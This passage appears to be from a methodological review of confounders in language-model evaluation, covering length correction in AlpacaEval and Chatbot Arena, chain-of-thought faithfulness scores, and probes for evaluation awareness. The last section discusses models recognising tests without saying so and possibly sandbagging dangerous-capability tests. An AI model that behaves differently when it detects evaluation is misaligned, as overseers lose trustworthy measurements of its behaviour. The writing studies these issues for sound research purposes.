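The adjustment worked very well for Mixtral and for GPT-4 Turbo's verbose answers, but less well for the others. The gap between GPT-4's concise and verbose answers narrowed only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew slightly. The improvement for GPT-4 is clearer in relative terms. Its verbose score was 2.5 times its concise score before the adjustment and 1.6 times afterwards. Some of the remaining difference may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model told to be brief can leave out things the user wanted.

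The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places, while a version of Mistral whose answers were 28% longer fell eight. Open models trained with human feedback lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's preference for length.

Dubois and colleagues checked the length-adjusted win rates against the ranking from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. The adjustment raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test, which recalculates the correlations on many random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

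The Arena ranking is also an odd criterion for a score without length effects, because Arena voters favour longer answers too. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, reports this preference. If the goal were only to predict Arena votes, the best adjustment would probably keep some reward for length. The higher correlation is evidence that AlpacaEval's judge gave length more weight than voters did, but it can't show that the right weight is zero.

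### The truncation attack

A developer who knows about the correction can exploit it by cutting nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and keeping in full only those that are much better than the baseline's and about the same length.

In a hypothetical case, a developer keeps 40 of a model's 805 answers at full length and cuts the rest very short. The 40 win 75% of the time and the others always lose, so the raw win rate is 30/805, or 3.7%. The regression attributes the short answers' losses to their length. It therefore predicts that the model would have done well on all 805 instructions if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. But the developer selected the 40 answers for being good, so they don't represent the rest.

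When Dubois and colleagues carried out the attack on GPT-4's answers, the length adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They responded by adding regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and they report no perceptible effect on ordinary models.

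They also tried two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate stratifies by relative length, averaging the win rate on instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's with the win rate on those where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Points gained by truncation | Relative spread across verbosity prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
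|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Stratification does badly against truncation because a few carefully chosen answers can fill one of the two groups, which then counts for half the score. The length-normalised win rate resists truncation better than the regression. Dubois and colleagues still prefer the regression, partly because its result behaves like a win rate, in that the baseline gets 50% and swapping the two models turns 30% into 70%.

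### Whether length is part of quality

Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator". In their account, a model affects the judge's preference directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length, and only the direct path should count. Their method follows techniques for estimating a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of one variable on another when a mediator is held at a chosen value. If *Y*(*m*, ℓ) is the judge's preference when model *m* writes the answer and the length difference is set to ℓ, the controlled direct effect at equal length is

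$$\text{CDE}(0) = \mathbb{E}[Y(m,0)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(b,0)]$$

The second term is 50%, since it compares the baseline with itself. GPT-4's adjusted win rate of 30.2% therefore corresponds to a direct effect of −19.8 points. Its raw deficit was 34.2 points, so about 14 points of that would be due to its shorter answers.

This reading requires that nothing unmeasured influences both the length of an answer and the judge's preference. Useful content is likely to do exactly that:

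```
model           →  useful content, length, judge's preference
useful content  →  length, judge's preference
length          →  judge's preference
```

An answer that covers three causes of a problem is usually longer and better than one that covers a single cause. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation may add both length and quality. The length coefficient includes the value of that explanation as well as any preference the judge has for long text. In the worked example above, φ was 0.6 and the adjustment lowered the win rate from 61% to 50%. Those 11 points were bias if the judge was simply impressed by length, but real merit if longer answers won because they contained more useful information. Statisticians call removing real merit in this way over-adjustment, and the preferences and lengths alone can't show which case applies.

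In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtract that pattern. They state the assumption this requires, which is that the expected difference in true quality between two answers is zero, whatever their lengths. This is clearly false for some collections of answers, but it can be roughly true of others.

On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better, the correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on average, with changes ranging from −1.0 to +9.2. If the longer answers had usually deserved to win, removing the reward for length should have lowered accuracy. For most of the models, the correction therefore removed more length bias than deserved credit for longer answers on this dataset.

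### Comparing answers of matched length

Hu and colleagues argue that length is more than a nuisance because it affects win rates mainly through "information mass", the amount of information in an answer. They treat information mass as one part of an answer's quality. The other part is desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length.

Hu and colleagues' best evidence is that extra text doesn't always help. When they repeated GPT-4's answers three times, the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily. But people rarely pad answers so crudely, and the judge might still favor more plausible padding. Information mass is also a weak measure of merit. They calculate it from the text's entropy, a statistical measure of variety, which tends to rise with length whether or not the added information is useful to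 the reader.

They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the AlpacaEval instructions within five ranges of length, and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which average 364 words:

| Words requested | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
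| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The regression removes most of the variation except in the last row, where it turns a comfortable lead into a clear loss. This is probably because almost none of the answers in that row were close to the baseline in length. The tanh function is nearly flat for such large differences, so the length term is almost the same for every instruction and the regression can't separate it from the model term. If so, the 36.2% figure is mostly extrapolation.

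Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, uses these five sets of answers as opponents. A 500-word answer from the tested model is compared with GPT-4 Turbo's answer from the 400–600 word range, and a 150-word answer with the one from the 0–200 range. This design stratifies the comparisons by length, so it doesn't have to assume a shape for the length effect or predict how a model would do at a length it never uses.

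The length-controlled win rate predicts how a model would do if it wrote as much as the baseline, whereas AdapAlpaca measures how the model does at its own answer length, against an opponent told to write about as much. These opponents vary in strength by the judge's own standard, with win rates from 20.7% to 71.2% against the ordinary answers. Two models that write at different lengths therefore face different opponents, so their AdapAlpaca scores can't be compared as directly as raw win rates can.

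To compare the methods with human judgement, Hu and colleagues had 25 people assess answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote under three prompts. The "quality enhancement" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The figures are win rates in per cent:

| Prompt | Raw: judge | Raw: people | Length-controlled: judge | Matched: judge | Matched: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
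| Detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Quality enhancement | 70.2 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

They conclude that the length-controlled win rate is badly misaligned with people, since it differs from the raw human figures by up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair because people judged the answers at their actual lengths, while the length-controlled figure is a prediction for equal lengths, so the two should differ if length matters. It is fairer to compare the judge with people on the same pairs of answers. The judge and people differ by 3 to 5 points on the original pairs and by about 1 point on the matched pairs, so matching does seem to remove a source of disagreement.

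The last row is the clearest case of over-adjustment. According to the regression, the quality enhancement prompt only made answers longer. Against opponents of similar length, the same answers won about 58% of the time, and people agreed. Part of that lead may come from weak opponents, because asking GPT-4 Turbo for a set number of words seems to make its answers slightly worse. Its answers in the 200–400 word range were almost as long as its ordinary ones but won only 47.3% of the time against them. The regression may therefore have removed about five points of real improvement.

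The length ranges used for matching are wide, so a 30-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one, which may partly explain why concise answers still lost about 70% of their matched comparisons. Matching also removes any credit for choosing a suitable length, as does the length-controlled win rate. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive. The judge preferred a rambling answer of several hundred words to a shorter one, while people preferred the shorter one. When both answers rambled, the judge and people agreed, but the comparison could no longer penalise a model for writing an essay in reply to a simple question.

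Hu and colleagues object that length does influence human preferences, so correcting for it afterwards is unreliable. But if people are right to value length, matching answers by length discards that value too. The stronger argument for matching is that it relies on actual comparisons instead of a fitted curve.

Both methods are most useful for judging gains in win rate that developers could have achieved by lengthening answers. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made the answers of three Tülu 2 models about 40% longer. It raised their raw win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points and their AdapAlpaca win rates by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so most of the gain remained against opponents of similar length. A user who wants thorough answers would have good reason to count the rest of the gain too.

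### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena faces the same choice with human voters. It rates models with the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression in which each model has a strength β and the probability that A beats B depends on the difference between their strengths. In August 2024 LMSYS added terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k Z_k\Big)$$

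The four style features *Z* compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, then normalised. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. AlpacaEval's length term is the same for both pairs. Also unlike AlpacaEval, the Arena uses the same style coefficients for every model, so a single model's voting record has less influence on its own correction.

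| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that a one-unit increase in the normalised length feature raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%. Adding length to the regression shrinks the formatting coefficients by about half to three quarters, presumably because long answers tend to contain more formatting. Without length, the regression would greatly overstate how much voters like lists.

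When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, but only to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, so formatting affected its rank considerably even though the formatting coefficients are small. How far a model moves depends on how unusual its style is and how much voters care about style.

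Users can reasonably prefer answers that are well laid out, so a rating without style control is a good measure of what voters like. The adjusted rating estimates what they would prefer if style were equal. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and that length may be associated with real quality, and it proposes randomised trials of length and formatting. Such trials could vary the presentation while keeping the content the same, which neither regression can do.

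The Arena, now a company, still uses this approach. Its *FAQ* explains that it uses Bradley–Terry partly because the model extends easily to extra features such as style. The company, then called LMArena, released open-source ranking code that includes this extension. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. It has also experimented with controlling for sentiment, but cautions that a positive tone may go together with better answers. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

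According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently in web search than in ordinary chat, so it made the unadjusted rating the default for search. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary conversations, and added two more terms to the regression. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in these comparisons, and the other corrects for an advantage to models from the same developer as the model that answered earlier in the conversation. Adjusting for an answer's position on the screen carries little risk of over-adjustment, because position isn't part of an answer's quality.

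## Chain-of-thought faithfulness scores, answer order and accuracy

Some evaluations examine the reasoning a model writes before it answers, called its chain of thought. For example, a model given a multiple-choice question about what percentage of people own four televisions might write that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and then choose that option. Developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading this text, but that works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard term "faithful" for stated reasoning that accurately represents the process behind the model's answer.

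Nobody can observe that process directly, so Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. If it did not, the reasoning may be post-hoc, meaning the model produced it after the answer was already settled. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls the answer's dependence on the reasoning "necessity", and notes that necessary reasoning can still leave out parts of the prompt that influenced the answer.

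### The same-answer measure

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needs less computation: the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. They treated a higher share as a sign of less faithful reasoning. They tested a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. On seven of the tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the same answer both ways more often than the 13-billion-parameter model did. On six, the 13-billion-parameter model was more faithful by this measure than every other model, larger or smaller. Lanham and colleagues suggested choosing a less capable model where faithful explanations matter.

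Their explanation was that a large model may already be confident of the answer without reasoning. The largest model's results fit this explanation. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it got 96% right without reasoning, and reasoning changed its answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it got 28% right without reasoning, and reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time. Across the eight tasks, accuracy without reasoning has a rank correlation of −0.92 with faithfulness as measured by cutting the reasoning short.

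### Weak models that favour one letter

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the experiment on the same eight tasks with 15 open models. These were three sizes of Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), six of Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion), and five of FLAN-T5 plus the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion).

The smallest Pythia model chose the same letter almost every time, so its answers with and without reasoning matched on 90% to 100% of questions in every task. By this measure, it would be extremely unfaithful. On TruthfulQA, where the original data always list the correct answer as option A, its accuracy without reasoning was 100%, but it fell to 26% after Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options.

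They also tried giving the options in one order when the model reasoned and in another when it did not. A model that favours a letter will then usually end up with a different answer. These are the results on ARC Challenge:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer, same order | Same answer, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 24.8% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Pythia 1B | 25.4% | 38.2% | 22.8% |
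| Pythia 2.8B | 25.4% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.1% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.7% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

When the answer order stays the same, the smallest and largest models look unfaithful and the middle ones look better, much as Lanham and colleagues found. When the order changes, the Pythia models' answers all match at about the chance rate, and only the more accurate Llama models often repeat their answers.

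Changing the order between conditions mixes two effects, since an answer might change because of the reasoning or because of the order. Bentham and colleagues therefore preferred to normalise the original measure:

$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of same answers with and without reasoning}}{\text{share of same letters before and after shuffling}}$$

The denominator is the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter when it answers twice without reasoning, once with the options shuffled. If a model repeats its answer on 90% of questions and picks the same letter after shuffling on 90%, its normalised score is 1. If it picks the same letter on only 30%, the score is 3, because letter preference no longer explains most of the repetition.

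Normalisation removed most of the V-shaped pattern in the Pythia models. The larger Llama 2 models still looked less faithful than the smaller ones, although the drop now began at 7 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The correction therefore undermined the finding about small models but not the one about large models.

### A correlation partly built into the score

Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in unfaithfulness across models and tasks (R² = 0.025) before normalisation removed the effect of letter preference. Afterwards it explained 74% (R² = 0.740), and more accurate models appeared less faithful. When the options came in different orders, R² was 0.862. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful, and they caution against using changed answers to measure faithfulness.

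The formula itself accounts for some of this correlation. Consider four invented models answering questions with four options, where the correct letter is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. Reasoning has no influence on any of them, and guesses are fresh each time:

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
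| Always guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Knows 60%, guesses the rest | 70% | 70% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4 |

All four models ignore their reasoning completely, but their scores range from 1 to 4, exactly four times their accuracy. When the options are shuffled, a more accurate model more often picks the same answer under its new letter, which shrinks the denominator and raises its score. The normalisation corrects for letter preference, but it also makes less accurate models look more faithful.

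Even without the denominator, high accuracy limits how often an answer can change. Llama 2 70B got 92.35% of the ARC Easy questions right without reasoning and 91.80% right with it. The two sets of answers agreed on 91.9% of questions, but at those accuracies they had to agree on at least 84%, whatever role the reasoning played.

### What a comparison at fixed accuracy would add

Accuracy could still affect how much a model actually relies on its written reasoning, because a model that can recall an answer has less need to work it out. Reliance would then be a mediator between accuracy and the score. Alternatively, accuracy could raise the score without changing reliance, as in the invented models. Either effect would produce the correlation that Bentham and colleagues found.

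Comparing models with equal accuracy would help to separate the effect of accuracy from that of reliance on reasoning. Suppose another invented model answers 60% of questions reliably without reasoning and guesses the rest, which makes it 70% accurate. With reasoning, it is 100% accurate. Its two sets of answers match on 70% of questions, giving a normalised score of 2.8. The model that could reliably answer every question without reasoning scored 4. Both models are 100% accurate with reasoning, so the difference of 1.2 comes from how much their accuracy depends on it.

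The adjustment must control for the model's accuracy when it reasons. Also controlling for its accuracy without reasoning would remove most of the difference the measure is meant to detect. Selecting only questions the model answers correctly both with and without reasoning would be useless, because its two answers would always match.

Bentham and colleagues' results contain one rough comparison of this kind. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the FLAN-T5 models with 248 million and 783 million parameters got 29.0% and 27.7% right with reasoning. When the options were reordered, they repeated their answers on 48.7% and 33.6% of questions. Something besides accuracy must explain that gap. Because both models scored near chance, consistency in their mistakes is a more likely explanation than knowledge of the answers.

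Editing the reasoning is a better way to hold correctness fixed. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the positions after each swap. Xin then replaced one written step with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. If the remaining steps and the answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the answer depended on the written steps.

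Across 25 models, how often a model followed the edit correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of its own steps. Xin then kept only the problems on which those steps had been correct up to the edit. Among the 12 more capable models, larger ones still followed edits more often (a rank correlation of 0.80 with size).

This trend is the opposite of Lanham and colleagues' result, probably because the models could rarely recall the answers to this task. When the capable models didn't write out the steps, they averaged 4.1% accuracy on problems with four or more swaps, where guessing gives 4.2%. A more capable model can therefore depend less on its reasoning when it can answer directly and more when it can't.

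Xin concludes that measured reliance reflects more than accuracy, but the adjustment is incomplete. To follow an edit, a model must also carry out the remaining swaps correctly, and correct steps before the edit don't guarantee that. When capable models failed to follow an edit, they mostly made new mistakes rather than returning to the true positions, which no model did in more than 6% of edited runs. Differences in accuracy after the edit could therefore explain part of the trend.

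Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, varied knowledge by giving four models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. They then replaced one word of the model's reasoning with its antonym. On questions that mainly required knowledge, the edit changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English nine times. On questions that mainly required reasoning, the figures were 73 and 40.

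The contrast suggests that models rely less on their reasoning when they can recall the answer. If they were just easier to disrupt in Yoruba, the imbalance should have been similar for both kinds of question. But only 35% of the Yoruba responses were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the comparison covers a selected group. Models were less confident in the languages where they relied more on reasoning, but within a language, their less confident answers did not rely on it more. Knowledge probably explains some of the difference between languages, but confidence does not reliably predict how much a model relies on its reasoning for any one question.

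### Faithfulness and correctness in individual answers

The association Bentham and colleagues found does not persist in studies that examine individual answers. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label the reasoning behind four models' answers to questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and selective explanations.

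| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Here wrong answers are more likely to have unfaithful reasoning, with an odds ratio of 3.5. The reversal partly reflects a different idea of faithfulness. If a model recalls an answer and then writes a complete, orderly derivation, a reader may well call the reasoning faithful, though it is unfaithful by the same-answer measure. Readers may also find faults more easily in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. When Shen and colleagues compared automatic tests with the experts' labels, the test that cuts reasoning short averaged an F1 of about 41 across models and tasks, compared with 32 for random guessing.

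The pooled counts also mix tasks and models. TruthfulQA accounted for 79 of the 204 wrong answers with unfaithful reasoning, so part of the association could come from differences between tasks. On AQuA, Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%) but had slightly more unfaithful reasoning (26% against 22%).

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, did adjust for task and model. They inserted flawed reasoning into the output of 12 reasoning models on seven tasks. They counted a response as faithful if the insertion changed the model's position and the model either kept its reasoning and answer consistent or explained any change of mind. After they removed the average differences between models and between tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31. So a model that does unusually well on a task is not clearly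 more or less faithful there. This doesn't directly test Bentham and colleagues' result, because the adjustment removes overall differences between models, which may account for much of the correlation they found.

A measure published in November 2026 separates faithfulness from efficiency, and tests correctness independently of both. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, map which earlier steps logically support each later step and the answer. They then estimate how much the model's predictions depend on those supporting steps (*D*₂) and how much on the rest of the reasoning (*D*₁):

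$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

Efficiency concerns whether the model depends on steps that lead to the answer or on detours. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers using Cliff's delta, the probability that a wrong answer has the higher score minus the probability that a right one does. For the largest of their five models, delta for unfaithfulness was 0.19 and 0.15 on two mathematics datasets and −0.18 on questions that combine several facts. The other models showed no consistent pattern either. However, unfaithfulness in the final answer step rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80.

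Accurate and weaker models may rely on their reasoning to different degrees even though the faithfulness score is not linked to correctness. The score is a ratio, so a model with *D*₁ = 0.02 and *D*₂ = 0.08 gets the same 0.2 as one with *D*₁ = 2 and *D*₂ = 8, although the first model's predictions depend on the reasoning a hundred times less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that training a model to improve on one faithfulness measure did not consistently improve it on others.

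## Evaluation-awareness probes and prompt format

People also read a model's reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, and its score would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment.

Models don't always mention it when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%.

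In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) directly asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as evaluation or deployment. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts, compared with about 0.92 overall for people. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models on a newer set of 746 transcripts.

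Asking a model whether it is being evaluated may itself trigger evaluation awareness, so some researchers look for that awareness in the model's internal activity.

### Linear probes

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

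$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

The probe labels the prompt "evaluation" if the score is above a threshold. Researchers can choose the weights by subtracting the average activations on deployment prompts from the average activations on test prompts, or by fitting a logistic regression. The language model doesn't change.

If a probe can distinguish two sets of prompts, the model's activations differ between them, but the probe's success doesn't show which difference between the prompts is responsible. Benchmark questions usually follow a template, often with lettered options, so that an automatic grader can score the replies. Users' messages are mostly informal and have no fixed layout. A probe could therefore distinguish the two by layout alone, like the hypothetical detector that flagged multiple-choice prompts.

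Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem when training probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They built their preferred probe from pairs of texts that were nearly identical. Both texts in a pair contained a question about whether the model was undergoing an evaluation, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. On a standard set of test and deployment prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had picked up meaningful features of evaluation. It also labelled most prompts from three of four deception datasets as tests, including all of those about insider trading.

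The two baselines are too weak to rule out format as a confounder. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that a classifier that sees only which words each prompt contains separates the same standard set almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). That classifier had the advantage of training on the set's labels, but its success shows how much surface information was available. Nguyen and colleagues had also noticed that prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure, and that some of its mistakes were users' mathematics questions that looked like benchmark problems.

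### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two variables by building a dataset with all four combinations of context and format:

| Format | Evaluation context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Conversational | First lines of dialogues from MuTual | First messages from ShareGPT |

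ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. MuTual is a test in which a model reads a dialogue and picks the most sensible next line. The language model DeepSeek-V3 made the rewritten prompts. It first sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they required, then turned the suitable ones into multiple-choice questions or math problems. It was instructed to preserve the original task and not mention evaluation.

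Devbunova also controlled for length. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew equal numbers of ShareGPT messages from the same bands, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. This matching covered only the two groups that a standard probe is trained on, so the MuTual lines remained shorter and the rewritten messages slightly longer.

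DeepSeek-V3 had also sometimes included an answer in the question it wrote. Real benchmark prompts don't include one, so this made the rewritten prompts look less like benchmark questions. Removing the answers raised the share of rewritten prompts that a standard probe labelled "evaluation" from 55–70% to 94–95%.

The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, so format and context coincided. The retrained probe saw all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24:

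| Prompts | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual lines | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

With all four combinations, we can calculate the effect of each variable while holding the other fixed. For the standard probe, changing the format from conversational to benchmark raises the rate by 98.8 points for test prompts and 94.5 for deployment prompts, or about 97 on average. Changing the context from deployment to test raises it by 4.3 points in benchmark format and not at all in conversational format, or about 2 on average. For the retrained probe, the average effects are about 3 points for format and 96 for context.

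The standard probe's errors on rewritten messages are good evidence that it relied on benchmark structure. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal, impersonal tone without adding that structure, and the probe labelled almost none of these "evaluation". So neither formality nor machine rewriting in general explains the 94.5%. Nor does the choice of messages, because the probe classified the originals as deployment. The other layers gave nearly the same results.

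This finding doesn't apply directly to Nguyen and colleagues' preferred probe, because their training pairs shared a format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that kind of probe in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They used Nguyen and colleagues' method to build probes for ten Gemma models and scored the probes on Devbunova's prompts. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer but between 0.46 and 0.60 when averaged over all layers, so some of the best-layer result may come from picking the highest of 25 or more values.

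### Why regression could not have separated them

A researcher with only benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages might try to adjust for format by regression:

score = *a* + *b* × format + *c* × context + error

Let format be 1 for a benchmark layout and context be 1 for a test. In these data the two are always equal, so the equation reduces to

score = *a* + (*b* + *c*) × format + error

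The data determine the sum of *b* and *c* but not how to divide it. If test prompts score 10 points higher, then *b* = 10 and *c* = 0 fits as well as *b* = 0 and *c* = 10. More prompts of the same two kinds would not help. The same ambiguity affects probe training, since weights that detect format and weights that detect context would both classify the training prompts correctly.

The missing requirement is called overlap. Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that a prompt with characteristics *x* is a test. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out, adjustment requires

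$$0 < e(x) < 1$$

for every *x*. In the invented detector's data, *e* was 0.9 for multiple choice and 0.1 for free text. Here it is 1 for benchmark format and 0 for conversational format.

Test context and benchmark format are almost as hard to separate when they nearly coincide as when they coincide exactly. Suppose half of 2,000 prompts are tests, half have benchmark format, and the two variables agree for 99% of prompts. Their correlation is then 0.98. In a linear regression, this multiplies the variance of the estimated context effect by 1/(1 − 0.98²), or about 25, compared with uncorrelated variables. Separating the two effects depends on the 20 prompts where the variables disagree, and those may be unusual in other ways.

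Adjusting for more variables makes overlap harder to achieve. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) that researchers often add variables so that they are more likely to have covered all the confounders, but each addition also makes group membership easier to predict. Ten yes-or-no prompt features have 1,024 possible combinations, so 2,000 prompts would average about two per combination.

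Text is an extreme case of missing overlap. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider the effect of an email's politeness on how quickly people reply. The text determines whether an email is polite, so adjusting for all of it would leave no polite and impolite emails with the same text to compare. They instead adjust for a summary that keeps whatever else affects the outcome and discards information that only predicts politeness. This wouldn't work for the standard probe's data, because the summary would have to keep format, which affects the probe's score, and format alone identifies the tests.

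A factorial design solves the problem by including every combination of the variables, which supplies the missing cases. With equal numbers in all four groups, format and context are uncorrelated, and the comparison needs no assumption about the shape of either effect. But this works only for the variables the researcher crosses.

### Context or data source

Devbunova concludes that the retrained probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, but the design does not cross context with data source. Every test prompt comes from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT. Source therefore predicts context perfectly, so overlap fails again. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to recognise ShareGPT text, which could work just as well as recognising evaluation.

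The MuTual lines make this explanation plausible. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020) report in *MuTual* that the dialogues come from English listening exams for Chinese high-school students and have much simpler grammar than other dialogue datasets. A complete item has a dialogue and four candidate replies, but Devbunova used only the first line. One dialogue begins "Ma'am, you forgot your phone," which gives no sign of a test. Devbunova calls this group an approximation, yet the retrained probe labelled 100% of it "evaluation". The probe probably responded to the style of the exam dialogues or their shorter length.

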